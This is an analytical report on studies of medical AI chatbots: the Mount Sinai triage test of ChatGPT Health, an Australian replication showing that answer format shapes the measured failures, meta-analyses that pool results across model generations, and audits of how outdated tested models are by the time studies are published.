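The Mount Sinai team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs or blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, giving 960 answers. It had to choose one of four triage levels:

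- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The *Peer Review File* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which contains the journal's reviews and the authors' replies, explains how the study team set the reference standard. Ramaswamy collected guidelines for each scenario, then he and two other physicians independently chose a triage level. They agreed closely (kappa of 0.90). Thirty vignettes ended up with a single correct level and 30 with two acceptable neighbouring levels. ChatGPT Health's answer was acceptable 96% of the time on the vignettes with two levels, so the dispute is about the 30 with a single correct level.

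Only four of those 30 vignettes were emergencies, and they covered two illnesses, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each of the four had 16 variants, which gave 64 answers, and ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of them.

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (15.6%) |
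| Both | 64 | 33 (51.6%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (added later) | 128 | 0 |

The 51.6% is therefore an average of two very different rates. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) states that the tool under-triaged "more than half of cases" that needed emergency care, but the figure refers to repeated answers about four cases. The team added the last row of the table after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. Including those answers would make the under-triage rate 33 out of 192, or 17%. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so 17% isn't a better estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies.

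The failure on asthma is still worrying. ChatGPT Health identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of breathing trouble, but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool got textbook emergencies right but did poorly when it had to judge how long a patient could wait.

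ChatGPT Health also over-triaged people who could safely stay at home, recommending more care than they needed in 65% of answers, according to Lin in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The rate was 95.3% when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it included objective data. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the chatbot sent none of these patients to the emergency department, so the usual result would have been an unnecessary appointment.

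### What the March replication changed

The original prompt read partly like a patient's message and partly like an exam. It gave the symptoms under headings such as "About me" and "My situation", and limited the model to the information in the message. The model had to write an explanation of up to 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

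Before publication, a reviewer suggested that the model should answer freely instead of choosing from fixed options. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed options made the scoring reproducible. They hadn't tried any other wording, and they added the forced choice to the article's limitations. They also argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real people write.

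The Australian team tested the effect of the format on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, describe this March experiment alongside their later one. It had three steps:

1. They gave the models 17 new scenarios with the original restrictions, both in the structured style and in two styles closer to a patient's own words.
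2. They sent the patient-style messages again without the restrictions, and the models answered freely.
3. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned a triage level to each free answer.

On the patient-style messages, accuracy rose from 63.6% with the restrictions to 70.1% without them. The researchers had removed several restrictions and a system prompt (background instructions to the model) at once, so they then took one asthma case and changed only the answer format. Each model answered 25 times in each format.

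| Model | Chose emergency care from four letters | Recommended it in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The best evidence for the paper's argument is that three models recommended emergency care in their own words but usually chose a less urgent option when answering by letter. A test that recorded only the letters would have suggested that the models couldn't recognise the danger. The paper's original title accordingly attributed the failures to "evaluation format, not model capability".

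But all 250 answers in the table are about one case, which wasn't among the Mount Sinai vignettes. On the Mount Sinai asthma case without objective data, the effect on GPT-5.2 was the opposite. It chose emergency care in all 16 variants with the exact original prompt, but recommended something less urgent in all four free-text runs.

### The original vignettes in four formats

In the later experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 original vignettes, using one of the 16 variants of each. They rewrote each vignette as a patient's message, and a physician checked that the rewriting hadn't changed the facts or the urgency.

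| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording without the restrictions, free answer | 80.6% | – |
| Patient's message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

When given the patient's messages, the models now did worse if they answered freely, and the difference was largest for emergencies. The team changed the paper's title to "not only model capability".

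The high under-triage rate in free text is partly due to a gap in the scale. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had advised the patient to get care the same day, but the scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", and the judges chose the less urgent one. If a chatbot told the woman with the headache to see an eye doctor today, and to go straight to hospital if her sight faded again, these judges would probably mark it as under-triage. About 60% of the free-text answers across all the vignettes contained conditions like this that depended on something the patient had to check or report.

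Doctors may also disagree about whether same-day care is safe enough. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider ketoacidosis an emergency by definition. The physician who audited the replication thought that advising same-day care and listing clear warning signs was an appropriate first reply to someone who had the symptoms but no glucose meter. This physician's own choice of triage level met the Mount Sinai standard for only six of 15 contested answers.

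*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on the same 60 vignettes and also found that the effect of the format varies. Answering freely instead of choosing a letter raised accuracy by 16.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and lowered it by 10 points for the larger one. While the models were processing the patient's story, the researchers could tell from their internal activity whether a case was an emergency, about equally well in both formats. That signal was weaker when a model chose its letter. This fits the idea that a model can represent the danger and still choose the wrong option, although the study didn't examine ChatGPT Health or any other frontier model.

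### How much of the failure rate the format explains

The format can't be the whole explanation, because some models did well with the original prompt. The clearest comparison combines the two teams' results for asthma and ketoacidosis without objective data, where ChatGPT Health and two other models received the same 32 prompts.

| Model or product | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 32 |
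| ChatGPT Health | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 |

The prompts were identical, so any differences not due to chance must come from the models, their settings or the product built around them. Thirteen of Claude's 16 errors came in variants where a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The restrictions may still have made ChatGPT Health do worse than it would have in free text, but neither study tested that.

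The replication didn't include ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. The researchers used models through programming interfaces, without the product's own instructions or features. This meant they couldn't check another Mount Sinai finding, that ChatGPT Health's banner for a suicide crisis line appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

Their 17% under-triage rate is also not directly comparable with 51.6%, because they ran only one variant of each vignette. They point out that ChatGPT Health itself under-triaged just one of those four emergencies, but one answer per case can mislead. ChatGPT Health was right on their variant of the asthma case without objective data, yet it must have been wrong on at least 12 of that case's 16 variants. It made 28 errors on the asthma case with and without objective data, and at most 16 of them could have come from the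 version with objective data.

The March scenarios also have weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and a GPT model wrote them under a physician's direction, and Claude Opus 4.6 also took the test and judged the free-text answers. The ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, a much more obvious emergency than the early case at Mount Sinai, so the models' perfect score on it is little evidence about the original failure. The physician who checked the rewritten messages and audited the judges is one of the authors, who work at Macquarie University and the New South Wales health service and declare no competing interests.

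### Replies and later tests

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real use. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that in early 2026 it was open to only a limited number of users while OpenAI worked on its safety.

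The objection about conversations also applies to the replication, since none of its formats let the patient reply. But a real conversation could go worse than a single complete message, as it often did in the Oxford trial. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions without a simulated patient.

In April 2026 another group tested 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases, using four triage levels labelled A to D. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 emergency under-triage errors, all made with high reported confidence. In the Mount Sinai study, too, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence didn't predict whether its answer to a given case was right. The psychiatric study can't show whether ChatGPT Health has improved, because it used different cases and a different prompt.

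OpenAI reported in June that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in replies from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other physicians. The result is relevant to the asthma failure, but it comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, not the Mount Sinai vignettes. Mount Sinai said in February that the team planned to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

### Separating the product, the prompt and the cases

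The health section of ChatGPT today is a different product from the one Mount Sinai tested. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new model in March 2026, another in May and another by October. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a launch to adults across the US on 23 July, under the new name "Health in ChatGPT". The company can also change the product's background instructions, its use of connected records or its safety features without changing the name. The Mount Sinai team may itself have tested two versions, because it ran the stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test.

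Changing only the instructions can make a model appear better or worse. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to act as a triage clinician and choose one of four levels, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the patient's messages rose from 74.2% to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%.

Suppose, then, that a new study finds ChatGPT Health under-triaging only 10% of emergencies. If the researchers used free answers and new cases, the improvement could come from the product, the prompt or the cases. Three comparisons would separate them, each changing one thing:

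| Comparison | Product | Prompt | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's published answers and a rerun today | **Changed** | Same | Same |
| Original prompt and free answers, both today | Same | **Changed** | Same |
| Original cases and new cases, both today | Same | Same | **Changed** |

The rerun should include all 16 variants and several runs of each. Physicians who don't know which version they are reading should score the free answers, using a rule agreed in advance for advice such as "be seen today". The new cases should cover more than two kinds of emergency, and the same kind of panel should set their reference standard.

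Checking for contamination also requires new cases, because the original vignettes and answers are public. To help show whether the old and new cases are equally difficult, researchers could run both sets on an unchanged open-weight model released before the vignettes were published.

These comparisons still couldn't show how the January version of ChatGPT Health would have answered in free text. All of its published answers are responses to the original prompt, and only OpenAI could restore that version to test it with other prompts.

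## Reviews that average over several generations of models

The 51.6% under-triage rate for ChatGPT Health was an average of two very different rates, one for asthma and one for ketoacidosis. A review that combines dozens of studies can hide larger differences, because it may average over models as well as illnesses. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies and found an accuracy of 52.1%. The models included in that figure range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

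### What a pooled accuracy measures

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. If study i found an accuracy of pᵢ and has a weight of wᵢ, then

pooled accuracy = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ

Averaging works well when every study measures the same thing, such as the effect of one drug at one dose. The results then differ mainly by chance, and averaging cancels out much of that variation. Reviewers of chatbot studies usually can't assume this, so they use a random-effects model, in which the true accuracy may differ from study to study. Each study's weight is then 1/(vᵢ + τ²), where vᵢ is its sampling variance and τ² is the estimated variance between studies. When τ² is large, a study of 20 cases counts for almost as much as one of 400.

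The random-effects model allows for differences between studies, but it still produces an average. Suppose ten studies of an older model each find an accuracy of 50%, and two studies of the same size find 80% for a newer one. The pooled accuracy is

(10 × 50% + 2 × 80%) / 12 = 55%

Suppose a review gives equal weight to ten studies of an older model, all reporting 50% accuracy, and two studies of a newer model, both reporting 80%. The average is 55%, which is neither model's accuracy. If researchers then publish ten more studies of the newer model, all at 80%, the average rises to 66% although neither model has changed. The confidence interval around the original 55% runs from about 48% to 62%, which excludes the newer model's score. The interval measures uncertainty about the average, so readers can learn little from it about how far a particular model may be from that average.

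### The 52.1% figure

Takita and colleagues searched for studies published up to June 2024, and their review appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025. Of the 83 studies, 54 tested GPT-4 and 40 tested GPT-3.5. Only two tested GPT-4o, and one tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the review. The pooled accuracy of 52.1% (95% interval 47.0% to 57.1%) therefore mostly reflects the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

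Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians. The review classed trainees and residents as non-experts and everyone more senior as an expert.

| Compared with the models overall | Physicians' lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The interval in the second row is wide enough for chatbots to be 14 points better or 15 points worse than junior doctors, so the row does not show that the two are equally accurate.

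The breakdown by model is weak evidence that newer models are catching up with experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were significantly less accurate than experts, whereas GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were not. But each of those three appeared in only two to four studies, and with so little data even a large gap may not be significant. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, illustrates the problem. The review listed GPT-4, but not GPT-4V, among the models slightly ahead of non-experts. Yet of the two, only GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than experts, and it appeared in 54 studies, compared with nine for GPT-4V.

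The review rated 63 of the 83 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because they used few cases or because nobody knew whether the cases were in the model's training data. Restricting the analysis to the other 20 changed little. The review adjusted its comparison with physicians for specialty, type of task and several other features, but not for the model's release date.

Other writers tend to leave out the dates when they cite the result. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, an article from November 2025, gives 52.1% as the average diagnostic accuracy of "AI models", without naming the models or the period. Its criticism that the review doesn't account for prompts is fair, but it doesn't criticise the age of the models, even though GPT-5 had been out for three months by then.

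### Thirty comparisons with clinicians

*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025), a review in *JMIR Medical Informatics*, covered 30 studies, 19 models and 4,762 cases. Its newest model was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were again the most commonly tested. The reviewers judged 20 of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

Clinicians were more accurate in 20 studies and the models in ten. The article misprints the clinicians' share as 33.7% instead of 66.7%. The count somewhat favors the models, because the reviewers recorded only the best model from each study that tested several.

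At least a dozen of the 30 studies are also among the 83 that Takita and colleagues reviewed, so this result doesn't independently confirm the gap they found between models and experts.

The best model's accuracy on the main diagnosis ranged from 25% to 97.8%, and both figures are for GPT-4. It scored 97.8% on 45 published cases in March 2023 and 25% on cases of two inherited inflammatory diseases that August. The choice of cases can therefore change a score by more than 70 points under the same model name, far more than the difference between model generations in most studies.

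### A count of 4,609 studies

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) covers far more of the literature because its authors used language models to help with the review. It includes 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025, on uses that include patient education as well as diagnosis. The last-named author, Eric Oermann, led the NYU comparison of general and specialised chatbots.

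| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the studies, or about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of those tested. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month before the period ended, so very few of the studies, if any, can have tested it.

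Models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons. This figure doesn't measure the models' accuracy, and humans didn't necessarily win the other 67%, since some comparisons may have been ties. A one-point lead on 20 cases counts as much as a 30-point lead on 500. The share also depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. If researchers had tested more medical students and fewer specialists, the overall figure could have been quite different with the same models.

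New model releases affect the figures on study design less than they affect the 33%. The design figures still need updating, because researchers have published more randomised trials since September 2025, including the one by Agweyu and colleagues in Kenya.

### Splitting the results by model version

In the invented example, reporting the two models separately would recover the 50% and the 80%. Reviewers can do this formally with a meta-regression, which relates each study's result to features of the study. With release date as the feature of interest, a simple version is

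log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × release date + c × other features + unexplained variation

where p is the accuracy and b shows how fast the odds of a correct answer rise with newer models. Reviewers can also replace the date with a marker for each version.

*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 41 articles on exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology.

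| OpenAI models | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59.3% | 54.2% to 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.4% to 85.0% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 90.1% | 88.0% to 91.9% |

The model version explained about 55% of the variance between results. No other feature tested, such as where the questions came from or whether the answers were likely to be online, explained more than 3%. A single average for all three groups would have hidden the main finding.

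Accuracy rose from 59% with the older models to 82% with GPT-4, a factor of 1.4. The article describes GPT-4 as about three times more likely to answer correctly, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The split worked partly because the tasks were so similar. Cheverko and colleagues used only English questions with one best answer, left out image questions where they could, and took each model's first attempt without special prompting. Studies of diagnosis vary much more. The newest OpenAI group in the analysis ends with o1, so any figure for the models of late 2026 based on its trend would be a prediction.

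### When the newer models had different cases

In the review by Takita and colleagues, one study found that GPT-3 put the right diagnosis first in 65% of 48 vignettes of common and severe conditions, and another found that GPT-4 did so in 39% of 70 *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences. Someone who sorted these two results by model would conclude that GPT-3 was better, even though the models were tested on different cases.

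Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a real example of this reversal in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*. They pooled 28 evaluations of diagnosis in eye disease and got an accuracy of 64.9% for GPT-3.5 and 55.9% for GPT-4. They think this is probably because one study of 422 unusually difficult cases tested only GPT-4.

That study can hardly be the whole explanation. If eight of GPT-4's nine results averaged 64.9% and the ninth were zero, a plain average would still be 57.7%. A random-effects model gives large studies somewhat more weight, but not much more when results vary as widely as these did. The two intervals also overlap heavily (50% to 77% for GPT-3.5 and 40% to 70% for GPT-4), so chance and other differences between the cases probably contributed.

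Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by averaging the differences within studies instead of the scores. Consider three invented studies:

| Study | Cases | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 70% | 80% |
| B | Easy | 66% | 78% |
| C | Hard | Not tested | 40% |
| Average | | 68% | 66% |

The newer model has the lower average, but it scored 10 and 12 points higher when both models were tested on the same cases. At least 20 of the 83 studies in the review by Takita and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, so the same kind of comparison would be possible there. It would show how much better GPT-4 did on shared cases, but not how accurate either model would be on new ones.

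Statistical adjustment is the usual alternative. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* (Nguyen, Bronson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies of radiology cases, and its unadjusted figures are hard to interpret.

| Model | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2% of 293 cases | 37.9% of 1,680 |
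| GPT-4 | 57.1% of 1,075 | 56.5% of 2,662 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.1% of 751 | 72.0% of 801 |
| GPT-4V | 33.5% of 1,023 | 42.3% of 2,306 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% of 368 | 57.2% of 1,403 |

The two figures in the first row could not both come from the same set of cases, because a diagnosis ranked first is also in the list. The second figure is lower because all 28 studies contributed to the right-hand column and only 13 to the left.

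GPT-4o also appears worse than GPT-3.5 at putting the correct diagnosis first, but about three-quarters of its cases in the right-hand column involved images, whereas GPT-3.5 worked only from written descriptions. When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for the use of images, the source of the cases and whether the model received the patient's history, the GPT-4 family had 1.84 times GPT-3.5's odds of including the correct diagnosis (95% interval 1.61 to 2.12).

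The adjustment produced a plausible result, but it can only correct for differences that the studies recorded. The reviewers couldn't establish the length of the diagnosis list in 13 of the 28 studies, and they counted at least ten prompting strategies, too many to include in the regression. They also had no measure of how hard the cases were. Models did far better on written cases from private sources (86.5%) than on public ones (47.6%), the opposite of what contamination alone would produce. The public cases were often journal puzzles, so their difficulty is a likely reason.

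The year of a study is also a poor substitute for the model's release date, because researchers keep testing old models. In the same review, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 38.8% in 2024 studies to 26.1% in 2025 studies. Different test cases are a more likely cause of that drop than the better training and architecture of newer models, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest as an explanation. Improvements in newer models can't explain why an old model's score would fall. After adjustment, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant trend by year.

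Some reviewers choose not to pool results. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, from September 2026, reports only the direction and consistency of effects because the studies differed too much. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* does the same and finds that newer versions generally performed better. Readers learn less from such reviews, but they aren't given an average that fits no model.

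### Several versions under one label

Reviewers can sort results by version only if they know which version each study tested. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticised a review of language models in mental health care that pooled four results under "GPT-4". Zhang argues that the pooled figure "corresponds to no single system a clinician could deploy". On one test of identifying prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 51% with the June version.

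Studies that report only "ChatGPT" are even harder to match to a model, because free users began to get GPT-4o in May 2024. Zhang suggests using publication dates to narrow down the version, since a study published in September 2023 can't have tested one released that November. Reviewers could then repeat the analysis without the studies whose version is still unclear.

In the *JMIR Medical Informatics* review, only 18 of the 30 studies gave the version or the date of access. Even a recorded date may be wrong. The review's table lists a test of GPT-4o in December 2023, five months before OpenAI released it. That study also tested GPT-4, so December 2023 may be when it tested the older model.

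## How old the tested models are when studies appear

The evaluation lag, the time from a model's release to a study's publication, varies widely. Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health appeared less than seven weeks after the product's launch. The 2026 trial at Penda Health's clinics appeared about two years after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model it used. In 2026, several researchers measured the lag across large numbers of papers, which covered many uses of language models besides diagnosis. The newest model tested in a journal article is typically more than a year old when the article appears, and most of that time has usually passed before the authors submit it.

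### From 4 to 18 months in medical papers

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for work on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. They found 11,628 records, of which only 84 were randomised trials. A program then looked for the names of model families, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, in each title and abstract. It could calculate a lag for 5,775 records, about half of the total:

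lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest release in any family named

The mean age of the tested models when studies appeared rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of this rise was unavoidable, because researchers who published in early 2023 had almost no old chatbots to test, while those who published in 2026 had more than three years of older models to choose from.

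The method can also understate the lag. If an abstract named GPT-4, Bin Tareaf and colleagues used the date of the latest GPT-4 release before publication, even though the study might have tested the original version from March 2023. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead assumed the earliest release in each model family, the lag grew about twice as fast.

### How far newer models offset the ageing

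A model family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter, so the mean lag would rise even if researchers never changed which models they tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how fast the lag would have grown if every family had kept its 2023 share of the papers, to see how much difference the move to newer models had made.

Suppose that 80% of papers test a model family that will have no more releases, and 20% test one that its developer keeps updating. At first, the tested models in both families are one quarter old when the papers appear. Ten quarters later, the models tested in new papers are 11 quarters old in the first family and still one quarter old in the second.

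| | Papers on the old family | Mean lag after ten quarters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers keep the same habits | 80% | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = 9 | 8 |
| Half of those on the old family switch | 40% | 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5 | 4 |

Switching has offset half of the increase. In the real papers, the lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, and with the 2023 shares it would have grown by 0.753. The share offset is

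1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

or about 56%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 65%. Without any switching, the mean lag would have reached 10.9 quarters by mid-2026 instead of 6.1. Researchers are moving to newer models, but they would have had to offset the whole increase to keep the lag constant.

The lag grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter even among papers that named a model family with releases in 2024 or later, so old families don't account for all of the growth.

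### Randomised trials and discontinued models

Randomised trials usually give the best evidence on whether a chatbot helps, but the models in them were especially old. The model named in the median trial was seven quarters (21 months) old when the study appeared, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted online before peer review).

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because of which models researchers choose to test, and less because of how long trials take. Of the 58 trials in which they could date a named model, 36 (62%) named only model families whose last release came before 2024, compared with 16% of preprints. In the other 22 trials, the lag was almost the same as in other kinds of research.

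The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because a model tested in a slow trial is also more likely to be discontinued before the results are published. Suppose two teams publish in mid-2025. One began in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5, which was a few months old, and took two years. The other tested GPT-4o in early 2025 and published within months. The first team is classified as lagging because it tested a discontinued model family, even though it started with a recent model and the delay came afterwards.

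Dating GPT-4 from its latest release could also understate the lag for 11 of the other 22 trials, which named GPT-4. If one team had used the original version and published two years later, the lag would still be counted only from the latest release.

The 62% may be too high because Bin Tareaf and colleagues put "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, and half of the 58 trials had no version or similar detail in the title or abstract. If doctors in a 2025 trial used GPT-4o through ChatGPT and only "ChatGPT" appeared in the abstract, the trial would count as a test of a discontinued model.

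The size of the difference also depends on whether medians or means are compared. Trials lagged other empirical studies by 4.6 quarters when medians were compared. The difference in means was only 1.6 quarters, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials are too few to rule out an effect of duration.

### Before and after submission

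In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications that compared language models with one another or with a standard such as human performance. They came from several fields, and about three-quarters were related to health. The median age of the newest model at publication was 474 days.

| Year of publication | Median age (days) | Age exceeded by the oldest tenth (days) | Published after a successor's release |
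|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 365 | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 | 654 | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 | 996 | 92% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 | 1,295 | 97% |

A successor here is any later model in the same developer's line, whether or not it is better at the task. If a company releases a model every four months, nearly every paper that takes longer than that to appear will come out after a successor, so the 97% reflects how often companies release models as well as how slow research is. The trend is also uncertain because most of the 2023 and 2024 papers came from existing reviews, while nearly all of the 2026 papers came from new searches.

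For 545 journal articles with usable dates, Gabashvili split the model's age in two:

age at publication = age at submission + time from submission to publication

The median age of the tested models at submission was 299 days, and the median time from submission to publication was 137 days. These don't add up to 474 days, partly because medians don't generally add and partly because most of the 1,845 publications had no usable submission date. The model's age at submission was longer than the time from submission to publication in 77% of the articles.

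Of the 538 articles whose model had a known successor, 494 (92%) appeared after the successor's release. Of those 494, 398 (80.6%) had also been submitted after it. If journals had published every article on the day it arrived, the share appearing after the successor's release would have fallen only to 74%.

Individual studies can follow the opposite pattern. The Boston study of o1 was at *Science* for longer than the time between the model's release and the study's submission.

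The submission date is when the journal that eventually published the article received it. If another journal had kept the paper for five months and then rejected it, those months would count as time before submission. Peer review may therefore account for more than 137 days of the delay.

### Why the audits give different ages

Kim, Landman and Sundaram, writing in the *Journal of Endourology*, examined 5,343 medical papers that named a specific model, according to Gabashvili. The newest model in each paper had a median age of 14.2 months, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, found a shorter median of 281 days, about nine months, in 40 papers and reports.

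| Audit | Sample | Age of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical records | Mean of about 18 months in mid-2026 |
| Kim and colleagues | 5,343 medical papers | Median of 14.2 months, mean of 15.7 |
| Gabashvili | 1,845 publications in several fields | Median of 15.6 months |
| Gabashvili, health only | 1,426 publications | Median of 14.2 months, mean of 16.0 |
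| Iacono | 40 papers and reports | Median of about 9 months |

The figures are more consistent than they appear. The 18-month figure is a mean, which a few tests of very old models can raise, and it covers only the most recent quarter. The medians cover longer periods, including years when the lag was shorter. The two medians of 14.2 months come from samples that probably share some papers, so they aren't fully independent estimates.

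Iacono's figure is low mainly because 14 of the 40 items were preprints, whose tested models had a median age of 56 days. For the 25 journal articles, the median was 395 days, or 13 months, which is close to the figures in the larger audits. Iacono also chose the items by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, so their average doesn't describe the whole literature.

### Measuring the gap in capability

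A model's age doesn't show how much better the newer ones are. A year-old model may still be nearly the best available, and a small model released last week may be far behind. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) therefore measured how much less capable the tested models were than the best available.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A plain average wouldn't work, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method that also underlies many school exams. A common form of it is

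expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both of their tests.

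The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 papers from OpenAlex, an open index of research. A DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested named language models, in fields that included medicine, law, education and programming. For each paper, the gap is

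gap = score of the best model publicly available on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested

The median gap between the tested model and the frontier model was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. About 17% of the papers had tested the frontier model itself.

The average gap between the tested models and the frontier also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the tested models must have improved by roughly 8 points a year, about two-thirds as fast. Like the 56% offset in the medical papers, this shows that researchers adopted newer models too slowly to keep up.

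The median gap to the frontier fell from 12.63 points in papers from 2023 to 2.21 in those from 2024, then rose to 14.01 in those from 2025 and early 2026. It fell in 2024 even though the median age of the tested models in Gabashvili's sample nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. The likely reason is that many researchers had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and few models were much better than GPT-4 until late 2024.

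### The effect of assumed test dates

Gringras and Salahshoor needed each study's test date to find the best model available at the time, but only 877 of the 4,757 papers they could check in full gave it. For the others, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They then tried intervals other than 180 days.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
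|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
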